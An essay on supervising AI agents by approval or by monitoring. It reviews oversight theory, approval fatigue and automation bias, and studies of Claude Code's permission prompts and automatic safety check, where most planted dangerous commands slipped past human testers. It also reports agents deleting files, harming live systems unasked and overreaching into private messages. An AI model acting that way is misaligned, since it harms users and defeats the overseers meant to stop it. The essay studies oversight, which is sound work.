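# Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop supervision of AI agents: trust, responsibility and scale

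## The two arrangements and the claim made for them

Human in the loop and human on the loop are two ways to supervise an AI agent, an AI system that carries out a task in many steps and acts on other systems, for example by running commands, sending messages or making payments. With a human in the loop (supervised collaboration), an action takes effect only after a person has approved it or contributed to it. With a human on the loop (supervised autonomy), the agent acts by default, and a person monitors it and can stop, correct or reverse what it does. A common claim in AI governance is that approval secures trust and responsibility, that monitoring allows scale, and that an organisation can get the benefits of both by choosing between them according to risk.

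There is no agreed definition of an agent, as Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) acknowledges in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide for organisations that deploy agents. The framework instead describes features that agents have in common, namely some independent planning, decision-making and action over several steps towards a goal set by a user. A language model does the planning, and tools let it reach other systems, so that it can write to a database or move money. IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space, which is the range of things its tools and permissions allow it to do, from its autonomy, which is the degree to which it decides how to act. Autonomy is also separate from capability, since even a capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, as Feng and colleagues note in *Levels of Autonomy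 for AI Agents*.

### A gate and a switch

A company might use an agent to pay supplier invoices. The agent reads each invoice, matches it against the purchase order and the delivery note, and prepares a bank transfer. With a human in the loop, the transfer waits until a clerk in accounts answers an approval prompt, which is the agent's request for permission to take that one action. With a human on the loop, the agent sends the transfer itself while the clerk watches a screen of outgoing payments and can cancel one, ask the bank to recall it, or shut the agent off.

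Suppose the clerk goes on holiday and nobody replaces her. If her approval was required, no supplier gets paid, but if she only monitored the payments, they all continue, including the fraudulent ones.

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) define a person as in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective output without her contribution. Her role is constitutive, and they compare it to a gate. A person is on the loop if the process produces its output by default without her, but she can intervene to prevent, modify or override it. Her role is then corrective, and they compare it to a switch.

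The test settles cases that the loop metaphor leaves vague. A clerk who must click "approve" before money moves is in the loop even if she has not read an invoice for months, while a clerk who has ten minutes to veto each transfer is on the loop even if she reads every one. Engineers have long ranked automation by level, and these cases are adjacent on the scale that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to object and then acts. Baum and Laux argue that the scale presents a difference in kind as just another increment. If the clerk does nothing, the payment is blocked at level 5 but goes through at level 6. An overworked approver therefore creates a backlog, unless she starts clicking blindly, while an overworked monitor lets payments through that nobody has checked.

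Correction can also come at different times. In Baum and Laux's terms, a clerk who watches payments leave and can cancel one works synchronously. A clerk who reads yesterday's payment log each morning works asynchronously. She cannot stop a payment that has already taken effect, but she can change what the agent does tomorrow. Someone who sets limits before the agent runs and revises them based on the results exercises what Baum and Laux call anticipatory control. IMDA describes a payroll agent with such limits at Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy firm. Before each monthly run, the human resources director sets which employee records the agent may use, the maximum expense claims and the maximum total bank transfer, and the hardware blocks any action outside those limits.

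Many deployments mix the arrangements. If the invoice company requires approval only for payments above €10,000, its clerk is in the loop for large payments and, if she monitors the small ones, on the loop for those. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether a whole system "has a human in the loop" without specifying which decision is meant.

Baum and Laux conclude that, contrary to ordinary usage, oversight in the strict sense belongs to the on-the-loop role. They define a human overseer as someone the organisation has systematically prepared and positioned to monitor operations consciously and to intervene in ways that substantially reduce the risks. They regard an approver as a working part of the process. One person can hold both roles, but she may become too involved through approving to keep the distance that judging requires. Where the roles coincide, they recommend a second,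 independent person at another level of the organisation.

Some of this is true by definition, and Baum and Laux present it as conceptual work, with no measurements of their own. The substantive claim is that a required click gives no assurance that anybody looked. A monitor, though, has to stay vigilant over a process she does little to shape, and Baum and Laux warn that moving from in the loop to on the loop may make effective oversight harder. IMDA uses "overseer" more broadly, for people who approve as well as people who monitor, and comparing the two arrangements requires that broader sense.

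### From undersea vehicles to software agents

The levels of automation go back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people control underwater vehicles, manipulators and sensors from a distance. An experimental manipulator at MIT in those years let an operator store a series of commands, such as those for taking a nut off a bolt, and have the arm carry them out. The operator was on the loop, in today's terms, and could take back control at any moment by pulling the control stick or pressing a stop button.

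The debate on autonomous weapons made the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" familiar. In a 2012 report for Human Rights Watch, Bonnie Docherty sorted weapons by whether a human must initiate the weapon's action (in the loop), may abort it (on the loop) or plays no part in it (out of the loop). That November, the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, which it revised in January 2023. The directive distinguishes semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, from human-supervised ones, whose operators can monitor and halt an engagement. Some "fire and forget" missiles count as semi-autonomous, although nobody steers them after launch. So a human in the loop authorised a target but did not follow every step. Software raises the same question of how much one approval covers, since a person may approve a single command, a whole plan or a day's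 batch of payments.

A human is out of the loop when nobody can intervene in an AI agent's individual actions. Some writers add a human over the loop, who sets the agent's goals, limits and rules and reviews overall results without following single actions. This role is close to Baum and Laux's anticipatory control.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the line from Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels through the levels of driving automation to the scale of Feng and colleagues, which classifies agents by the part left to the user: at the low end the user is an operator or a collaborator, at the high end an approver or a mere observer. IMDA adapts the scale and illustrates it with payments:

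| Level of human involvement | What the person does |
|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Reviews and approves every action |
| Agent and human collaborate | Approves significant steps, such as any payment, and can take over at any time |
| Agent operates, human approves | Approves only critical steps or failures, such as a payment above a set amount |
| Agent operates, human observes | Approves nothing; may audit afterwards |

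At three of the four levels the person approves something, but the amount of attention this takes differs greatly from one to the next.

The terms are not yet used consistently. *Recursive Governance* (2026), a scheme for scoring the risk of agents, defines on the loop as an arrangement in which an action executes after a timeout unless a human intervenes. It uses "supervised autonomy" for a separate, looser level at which a human reviews logs once a day. Baum and Laux's test classes both as on the loop, the first synchronous and the second asynchronous. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) treats human involvement as a matter of degree, H = 1 − A, where A is the agent's autonomy on a scale from 0 to 1. The equation does not distinguish between needing a human's approval and allowing a human's veto. A clerk who can veto an action before a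 timeout and a clerk who must approve it might get nearly the same H, even though inattention lets the action proceed in the first case and blocks it in the second.

### The claim and its parts

Practitioners often describe the two arrangements as stages. Almost all the interviewees in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) agreed that a human in the loop is today's default, and many expected a move to on-the-loop supervision. One, discussing the energy industry, said that once confidence in a system has grown, "we can see how we can incrementally release the human". Others use both at once. Babak Hodjat, chief AI officer of the IT services company Cognizant, told TechTarget that employees there supervise its internal agents in both ways.

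The claim has respectable holders and a sensible core. Taken apart, it makes four assertions, and evidence could refute each of them separately.

1. Approval produces warranted trust. In *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (2026) the argument is that people will rely on agents in the early phases only if they see clear limits and know that humans can step in. Human checkpoints supply that assurance, and the organisation thins them out as the agent proves reliable. The assertion fails if the people at the checkpoints let the errors through.

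2. Approval secures responsibility. IMDA wants organisations to "make humans meaningfully accountable", and its means include human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, along with named duties for each team. The assertion fails if the approver could not have known that the action was wrong, or if nobody answers when harm occurs.

3. Monitoring allows scale. IMDA calls continuous human oversight of all agent workflows "impractical at scale", and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of chat applications with millions of users, where decisions come too fast for a human in the loop. *ProofAgent Harness* (2026), on the testing of agents before release, rates on-the-loop monitoring as more scalable than full review, with the proviso that the system must bring meaningful evidence and warnings to the monitor's notice. The assertion fails if one person can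 watch many agents but cannot stop them in time.

4. Choosing by risk gets the benefits of both. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends approval checkpoints, monitoring, batch review and AI-assisted oversight in a mixture that depends on how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. Agents that demonstrate reliability face fewer approvals, so that autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". *Beyond Automation* (2025) likewise holds that trust comes from matching an agent's independence with safeguards in proportion to its potential impact. The assertion fails if the harmful actions turn up on the side that nobody has to approve.

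Choosing by risk depends on escalation, in which the agent or an automatic check passes a case to a person. The invoice company uses a €10,000 threshold to decide which bills to escalate, so a fraudster who learns of it will send bills for €9,900. The amount is also only a rough measure of risk. A first payment to a new bank account may deserve more attention than a large one to an old supplier. IMDA therefore advises organisations to escalate unusual behaviour as well as high-stakes cases.

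The assertions also depend on each other in a less visible way. A company that relaxes approval because the agent has a good record is relying on the clerk who approved the agent's work. Two thousand approvals in a row are strong evidence for the agent if the clerk read the invoices, but very little evidence if she approved them out of habit. Trust in the agent therefore has to be warranted at the approval stage before the company can justify moving to monitoring.

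### Trust and responsibility, each in two senses

A clerk may trust an agent more or less than it deserves. Her trust shows in how often she checks its work and how quickly she approves it. How much trust the agent deserves depends on how often it is right, on which kinds of invoice, and on how bad its errors are. Her trust is calibrated when it matches this reliability, so that she accepts the good work and rejects the errors. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* identifies two failures of calibration: overtrust, which leads to neglect, and undertrust, which wastes what the agent can do.

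The same framework offers a formula for trust,

T = α₁E + α₂P + α₃(1 − U),

where E stands for explainability, P for the agent's past performance, U for uncertainty, and the three weights add up to 1. Higher trust then permits higher autonomy and less human oversight. The formula shows how the two senses slide into each other. If the agent starts to attach a fluent explanation to each payment, E rises and so does T, while the share of correct payments may stay where it was. As a description of how people come to feel trust this is plausible. As a rule for relaxing supervision it would reward presentation. A survey in which users report that an approval step reassures them is likewise evidence about trust felt; evidence for warranted trust has to come from errors that people caught or missed.

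Responsibility also has two senses, being blamed and being in control. An approval is logged under a person's name, so it is quickly clear whom to ask when something goes wrong, but that person may not have been able to prevent the harm. Suppose a fraudster has changed a supplier's account number, and the approval prompt shows the clerk only the supplier's name and the amount. If she approves the payment, she has authorised a theft that she could not have detected, however careful she was.

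The worry is older than AI agents. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) observed that automation was creating jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) say that effective oversight depends on what overseers can know about the system, what they can causally affect, whether they can hold their attention and act on what they see, and what motivates them. They write that where these conditions fail, overseers may end up responsible for outcomes they could not effectively influence. A rule or a legal duty of oversight can easily assign blame, but overseers also need information, time and authority to have control, and a company has to pay for all of them.

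### Approval fatigue and automation bias

Approval fatigue is the decline in people's attention as approval prompts repeat, until they approve without reading. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook written with the consultancy Capgemini, describes the mechanism without using the term: frequent checkpoints risk becoming routine approvals when there are more actions than people can review carefully.

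The time it takes to find each error helps to explain why. Suppose a careful reading takes two minutes and one invoice in a hundred is wrong. The clerk then reads for an average of three hours and twenty minutes for each error she can find. If the agent improves tenfold, so that one invoice in a thousand is wrong, she reads for more than 33 hours. As the agent gets better, she finds fewer errors per hour, and it is reasonable for her to be tempted to approve any given invoice without reading it. The rare bad invoice also looks much like the others and arrives after a long run of good ones. Coding agents that ask permission for each command have since made it possible to measure this habit.

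Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. It has a different cause from fatigue, which leads a clerk to skip the delivery note. A clerk with automation bias reads the note, sees that it lists forty chairs where the invoice lists sixty, and concludes that the agent must have a record of a second delivery. This can happen on her first invoice of the morning, though it is more likely when the agent has a good record. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, an announcement by Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI), describes the bias as over-trust in a system that has performed reliably in the past.

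The two problems need different remedies. Fewer prompts, or the rotation of approvers that the World Economic Forum suggests, should help against fatigue, but neither does much for a clerk who defers to the agent on principle. She needs something that makes her form her own view, such as training in how the agent typically fails, or the written justification that IMDA proposes before a person approves or rejects a high-risk action. Both problems also affect monitors. A clerk watching payments on a screen faces no prompts, so her attention can lapse without even a careless click as evidence.

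### Four measures

Comparing an accounts department with a fleet of driverless taxis requires some common quantities. Four of them cover most of what the claim asserts.

The catch rate is the share of harmful or wrong actions stopped by the overseer, or by a check that stands in for one. Suppose the invoice agent prepares 1,000 transfers a day, of which ten are wrong. If the approvers stop seven, the catch rate is 70 per cent and three bad payments go out. The rate is hard to measure because someone has to know which errors were missed, and that usually means planting some. The World Economic Forum recommends regular exercises on cases with known answers. A figure for good actions wrongly stopped is also needed, because a clerk who rejected every transfer would catch every error but block all the correct payments too.

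IMDA suggests two easier indicators, how often people override the agent and how long they take to respond. It treats a low override rate or a short response time as a possible sign of rubber-stamping. These indicators can help flag a problem, but they are poor substitutes for measuring how many errors people catch. A perfect clerk would reject the ten wrong transfers among the day's 1,000. A clerk who rejected ten at random would have the same override rate but would catch, on average, one error every ten days.

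Human minutes per action measures how much attention each arrangement requires. If each approval takes two minutes, 1,000 transfers take 2,000 minutes, a full day's work for slightly more than four people. One person monitoring five agents that each make 1,000 transfers in an eight-hour day has less than six seconds per transfer on average.

Fan-out is the number of agents one person can supervise at once. In the example, it is about a quarter for the approvers and five for the monitor, and this twentyfold difference is the gain people mean by scale. Fan-out doesn't measure the quality of supervision, and anyone can raise it by assigning more agents to the same clerk, so it is informative only alongside a catch rate.

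Time to stop is the time between the start of a harmful action and the moment a person halts it. An approver who catches an error prevents the harm, but when a monitor catches one, the harm has already begun and its size depends on the time to stop. For example, if an attack corrupts every transfer by an agent that makes 125 an hour, and the monitor halts the agent after 45 minutes, about 94 wrong payments have left the account. The bank may be able to recall some of them. When an approver misses an error, the time to stop may be longer, because a company that relies on approval has less reason to pay somebody to watch what happens afterwards.

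## Approving every command: permission prompts in Claude Code

Some coding agents ask for approval before each step, and the vendor can record the answers, so approvals can be counted. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, is one such agent. A developer describes a task, such as fixing a failing test, in ordinary language, and the agent reads the project's files, edits them and runs commands on the developer's computer until the task is finished. In Manual mode, which was the default until August 2026, the agent stops before an action, shows the developer the command it is about to run, and waits for an answer.

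The developer can allow the command once, refuse it, or choose "don't ask again", which creates a standing rule to allow it. Developers can also write such rules into a settings file. A rule allowing the Python interpreter, for example, lets the agent run any Python program without asking. Since a Python program can delete files or send data over the internet, that rule permits nearly everything.

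Users can switch between modes with a key press, according to Anthropic's documentation page *Permission modes*. One mode accepts file edits automatically, and in plan mode the agent first presents a plan for approval. A bypass mode skips the prompts, and Anthropic tells users to reserve it for isolated environments, such as virtual machines, where the agent can do no damage.

In Manual mode the developer is in the loop for each command that needs her click, the gate in Baum and Laux's sense.

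### How developers answer the prompts

Users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), in which the company explains why it changed the default.

This number alone proves little, because even a perfect overseer approves almost everything when dangerous commands are rare. People also reject commands for reasons other than danger, such as the agent testing the wrong file. Anthropic concedes that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but infers from the high approval rate that many users approve commands by reflex.

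The users' settings are better evidence, since someone who turns the prompts off has stopped reading them. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets shell commands run without a prompt (the shell is the program that carries out typed commands). Most of these rules are broad: 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% cover an interpreter such as Python's, which has much the same effect in practice. The share of users with a rule was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks. About 62% had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Anthropic doesn't say how many of those sessions ran in the isolated environments its documentation calls for. The 97% figure also excludes sessions without prompts, so it describes only people who still let the agent ask.

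In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked practitioners how they decide what to approve. They interviewed 18 people between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% that they skim them and 20.6% that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which Salerno and colleagues think is an underestimate. One interviewee objected that prompts cancel the gain in speed, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another approved without much thought when rushing to deliver.

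In the same survey, 76.6% claimed to check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully than others, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. If they do, they could approve most requests and still catch a decent share of the bad ones.

A second survey makes this harder to believe. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents, about four-fifths of whom used Claude Code. They found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files, at 21%, and highest for access to the internet and connected tools, at 36%. Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of their agent's code were about as likely as the others to often approve some type of action without close review (61% against 67%, a difference that chance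 could explain).

Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. Wu and colleagues suspected that heavy users both hear of more incidents and click through more prompts, but the gap remained after they adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This correlation in a volunteer sample doesn't show that awareness makes anybody careless, but it gives little support to the idea that telling developers about the risks is enough.

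Approval clicks are poor evidence of what users want. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a 16-person study of a tool for narrower permissions, only three participants read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss them. Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver work, and that software should not treat them as a preference to apply in future.

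### Why plans meet more resistance

When Claude Code presents a plan, users reject it 39% of the time, thirteen times the rate for single commands. So users do not just approve whatever the agent proposes out of habit. Some of the gap may come from who uses plan mode, but plans and single commands also differ in ways that should affect how much attention users give them.

Developers see permission prompts more often than plans. A plan comes at the start of a piece of work, whereas Anthropic says prompts require dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. Prompts also usually give developers less information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) compared the approval mechanisms of research prototypes and products. It found that plans and previews of file changes gave people the most information, while most prompts in products gave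 the least, showing a raw command on a single line.

A permission prompt can show a command without showing what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of how agents damage files, gives the example of a prompt to run "python3 setup.py". The command looks like routine installation, but approving it lets the agent execute whatever is in the script, which the prompt doesn't show. Problems with the user's review contributed to the damage in 105 of 290 reports. Of these, 80 involved automatic approval and 31 involved an uninformative prompt, with some overlap. The reports can't be used to calculate how often users catch harmful commands, because they leave out the cases in which a user stopped one, but they do show that some users had no fair chance to recognize the danger.

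Developers are also better at judging whether a plan is what they wanted than at judging whether something could go wrong with a command. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers stepped in when the agent misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, and 54% when it chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach. Only 34% stepped in because it was about to run a risky or destructive command, though this may be partly because such commands are rare.

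Many of the rejected plans were probably harmless proposals that the user wanted done differently, since rejecting a plan is an easy way to edit it. The 39% therefore doesn't measure how often users catch errors. The gap suggests that people engage with a request when it is infrequent, readable and about their own intentions. Experiments with planted errors can test whether they also find the errors in a plan. Approving a plan also does little to ensure that the commands that follow are correct. For example, the agent can carry out a sensible step such as "Clear out the old test data" in the wrong directory.

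### From approving to interrupting

Developers who tire of permission prompts can let the agent run and step in when they see a problem. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) tracks this shift in Claude Code usage records. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share had passed 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.

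Developers made this move from in the loop to on the loop individually. They relaxed approval even though the default required it, and without any measure of what their approvals had been catching. In the usual governance account, by contrast, an organisation relaxes approval once the agent's record justifies it.

Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change of strategy. New users approve each action, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and intervene when it needs redirecting. On this view, effective oversight means being in a position to intervene when it matters. Anthropic also concludes that a rule requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

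The evidence that these users are watching is weaker than the evidence that they stopped approving each action. They interrupted 9% of turns, or about one in eleven, and The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reported that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Anthropic had its own model classify the reasons for a sample of 500,000 interruptions. In 32%, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others interrupted because they had enough help to go on alone, wanted to take the next step themselves, or had changed their requirements. Preventing harm does not appear as a category among the common reasons. These users were steering the agent, which is useful, but the 9% figure does not measure how many harmful actions they would stop.

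Anthropic offers two other explanations for the rise. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and the default settings pushed new users towards approval. People who disliked the tool also presumably left before their 750th session. Among Anthropic's own staff, though, interventions fell from 5.4 per session in August 2025 to 3.3 in December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

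Wu and colleagues found no sign, in what developers reported, that experienced users made up for fewer approvals with other forms of care. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy were more likely to approve requests without close review in 48 of the 77 pairings of work activity and action type tested. More autonomy was not linked to greater use of safeguards in any of 110 pairings. Only 20% of all respondents logged or audited what their agents did.

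Users differ in how much they still monitor the agent. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop the agent when necessary, but 40.2% said they let it run with little active monitoring. The median turn in Claude Code lasts only about 45 seconds, so a user at her desk can keep up. Long turns are harder to follow, and the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between autumn 2025 and January 2026.

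Some agent runs now last all night. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer accounts published by Anthropic, describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who started an agent at 10 p.m. It worked until 5 a.m. and left him three pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. He could judge the changes in the morning, but if the agent had run a harmful command at midnight, he would not have been there to stop it until several hours later. Someone supervising at the keyboard could have stepped in much sooner.

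### One dangerous command for each tester

None of these figures measures how often people catch dangerous commands. To measure that, Anthropic commissioned a study with planted dangerous commands before it changed the default. The study compared human reviewers with auto mode, which automatically checks each action, allows safe ones and blocks risky ones. After a block, the agent tries another approach or asks the user.

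A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated in a coding study but not on what. They worked in a purpose-built environment and approved prompts. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. None of the dangerous commands ran. Anthropic then tested the automatic check on the same 1,053 commands.

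The testers blocked 143 of the commands, a catch rate of 13.6%. The check blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, while people blocked six that the check let through. From these four numbers the rest follows:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
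| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a company had run a command only when both the check and the person allowed it, the two together would have blocked 943 commands, or 89.6%. That is 0.6 percentage points more than the check alone would have blocked, and 76 points more than the person alone.

The table also suggests that the commands the check missed were harder for people to catch too. If the testers' catches had been independent of the check's, they would have stopped 13.6% of the 116 commands it allowed, or about 16, but they stopped six. Human approval therefore added less than the testers' overall catch rate would suggest, which undermines the common argument that people notice what machines overlook.

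Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session blocked it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who saw it after 50 or more prompts. This drop of over two-thirds is a measure of approval fatigue. The check's block rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose when to show the command, and if the timing was not random, testers who clicked quickly may have made up more of the late group.

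Late testers rejected only 5% of dangerous commands, hardly more than the roughly 3% of all prompts that real users reject. The comparison is loose because the two groups differ.

Fatigue nonetheless explains only the smaller part of the failure, because testers let through about five in six dangerous commands even early in the session, when they were fresh. Perhaps they could not tell what a command would do, or automation bias led them to assume that the agent had a reason for it.

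### Whether the result carries over

Anthropic sells the agent, which is more attractive to customers if it can run longer without interruption. The company says that among team and enterprise adopters, users of auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests. Anthropic also built the check that did better in the comparison. In the article, it does not list the dangerous commands or identify who wrote them, and if the writers used the same definition of danger as the check, the 89% figure may be too high. Anthropic also does not report how many safe commands the testers or the check would have blocked in the study. The closest figure comes from one customer, the software company Gusto, where about 10% of sessions contained at least one block, but it does not show how many of those blocks were mistaken.

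The setting probably made the people look worse than they are. Unlike a developer who sees a command aimed at her own database, a tester in an artificial project has no data to lose and cannot easily tell which commands are out of place. However, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more attentive, and some developers face far more than 50 prompts in a day. So 13.6% best describes the catch rate of people clicking through prompts in someone else's project. The rate could be considerably higher for developers working on their own projects, but it would have to be more than six times as high to match the check on the same commands.

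Approval can work much better under other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant attempted 11 actions that the assigned tasks required and seven that went beyond them, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who decided on each action individually could tell the two kinds apart, blocking 59.6% of the overreach while allowing 94.1% of the required actions.

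Their job was easier than the testers' in several ways. There were only 18 prompts, and each described the action in plain language, including the amount, the recipient or the data involved. Over a third of the actions were overreach, so participants found something to reject every few clicks, whereas a developer may go weeks without meeting a dangerous command. The actions Yan counted as overreach were also milder, and sometimes welcome. Thirty of 34 people approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight. The study thus gives approval limited support. Ordinary people catch over half of the errors when prompts are few, descriptions are readable and errors are frequent, but command prompts in a coding agent meet none of these conditions.

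Participants who approved everything spent 142 seconds on 18 decisions, about eight seconds each. At that pace, 200 prompts a day would take less than half an hour. The waiting and broken concentration are probably a bigger problem for a developer, because the agent stands idle until she answers and she cannot safely turn to anything else.

Yan also tested a remedy in which a third group wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and access to private information. The rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11 but did not make people more careful with those that remained. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, yet approved 66.8% of the overreach they were asked about, against 40.3% in the group prompted for every action. Overall, they blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach. Participants still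 reported high control under all the designs, and no rating differed reliably between the rule-writers and the others.

Anthropic's second comparison uses sessions from real use, so it avoids the objection that the projects were artificial, but it is open to other objections. Between May and June 2026, the company took sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm, from 0 to 10, and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Level 7 meant harm to a live system, such as deleting rows from a production database. At that level or above, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The rate was higher in manually approved sessions at every severity level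 Anthropic tested.

These percentages cover only flagged sessions, and the order could reverse across all sessions. If, hypothetically, the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions but 3% of auto mode sessions because the latter run longer, serious unrequested harm would occur in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions. Users also chose their mode, since auto mode was still optional at the time. People who keep manual approval may do so because they work on riskier systems, which would raise their figure even if they were good approvers. A model did the grading, and Anthropic reports no check of its grades against human judgement.

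The experiment is much stronger evidence than the production data because every command went to both a person and the check. The production data are consistent with the experiment but would not persuade a sceptic on their own. All the evidence, including surveys that Anthropic had no part in, suggests that manual approval as developers practise it is weak at catching dangerous commands. Only the vendor's word supports the claim that the check works as well in daily use as in the test.

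### The new default

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. Users who had set a different default might be asked once whether they wanted to switch, and large organisations had to opt in for the time being. According to a 22 October update to the article, auto mode would become the default the following week in most other Claude apps on these plans, which would extend it to people who are not programmers.

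In August, automatic approval became the default, so developers now have to opt in to approving commands themselves. Because the February study predates this change, it could treat the rise in automatic approval as at least partly users' choice. Later figures will also include developers who never changed the setting, so they will not be a reliable measure of growing trust.

A machine approver doesn't clearly fit either arrangement. It replaces the human approver and can block an action before it takes effect. But the actions it allows need no contribution from a person, so by Baum and Laux's test the user is out of the loop for those actions. She is on the loop if she watches the session and can stop it. If the agent asks her for permission after a block, she is back in the loop for that action. During an overnight run, she is neither in nor on the loop until she reads the results.

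A person can undo the work of an automated check by approving the actions it refers to her. In one group in Yan's study, a model reviewed each action and either allowed it or referred it to the participant. The model referred all seven cases of overreach, but the participants then approved 46.1% of them. Some of those approvals may have been deliberate, as with the call to the airport. Still, the model and participants together caught 53.9% of the overreach, slightly less than people caught when they reviewed every action themselves. A check that makes the final decision is therefore quite a different safeguard from one that refers doubtful cases to a person, even if both flag the same actions.

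People may not want a model to have the final say on whether an action is safe. In *Options, Not Clicks*, all 16 participants sided with a rule with a fixed scope when shown a conflict between it and a model's judgement that an action was safe.

The check does not take over responsibility either. An engineer at Gusto who uses auto mode told Vorwerck that "you're still responsible for what happens". He is probably right about blame, so the user now answers for commands she neither saw nor approved. Under manual approval she had at least approved them, though often without reading them. Control has moved to whoever builds the check, sets its limits and finds out what it misses. In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) warn that when AI systems oversee other AI systems, people may struggle to understand and verify the oversight. One way to verify it is to plant dangerous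 commands and see whether the check catches them. This is a better use of human attention than reviewing yet another prompt, but so far the vendor has done most of this testing.

Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems that customers depend on). The Gusto engineer already leaves auto mode and verifies each step by hand when he works on such systems, and the engineer at Nuro does the same before the agent sends comments on a colleague's code.

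A catch rate of 13.6% gives reason to doubt this advice. It still makes sense if a developer who picks out a few dangerous operations on a system she knows reads them quite differently from a tester on the fiftieth prompt. The survey by Wu and colleagues offers mixed evidence on this. Developers who inspect line-by-line previews of changes were less likely to approve destructive commands without close review. But the 65 respondents who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving without close review more often than the others for six of the seven types of action. The case for reviewing a few chosen commands by hand depends on how many errors a developer would catch, and none of these studies planted errors among commands that a developer had chosen to check on her own live system.

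## Checking an agent's plan and its results: experiments with users

Users of Claude Code reject 39% of its plans, but usage records can't show whether they reject the right ones, because nobody has marked which plans were bad. Researchers can measure this in an experiment, because they choose the tasks and know the correct answers. If taking part in an agent's work gives people calibrated trust, they should be better than onlookers at accepting good work and rejecting bad work.

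People can take part at several points, and Magentic-UI, a research agent from Microsoft that operates a web browser, offers most of them. The user can edit the plan before the agent starts, take over the browser while it works, approve irreversible actions, and check the answer at the end. She is in the loop when the agent must wait for her approval. She is on the loop when she takes over a running task, or when she checks the answer afterwards and can still correct something.

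Developers use a similar range of methods. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, who set limits in advance, worked on the plan with the agent, watched it run and reviewed its output. Much of this effort came before anything had gone wrong. But developers' oversight is not always thorough. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 30.8% of respondents reviewed changes step by step, and 42.1% sometimes skimped on reading the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information.

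### Editing the plan and approving the steps

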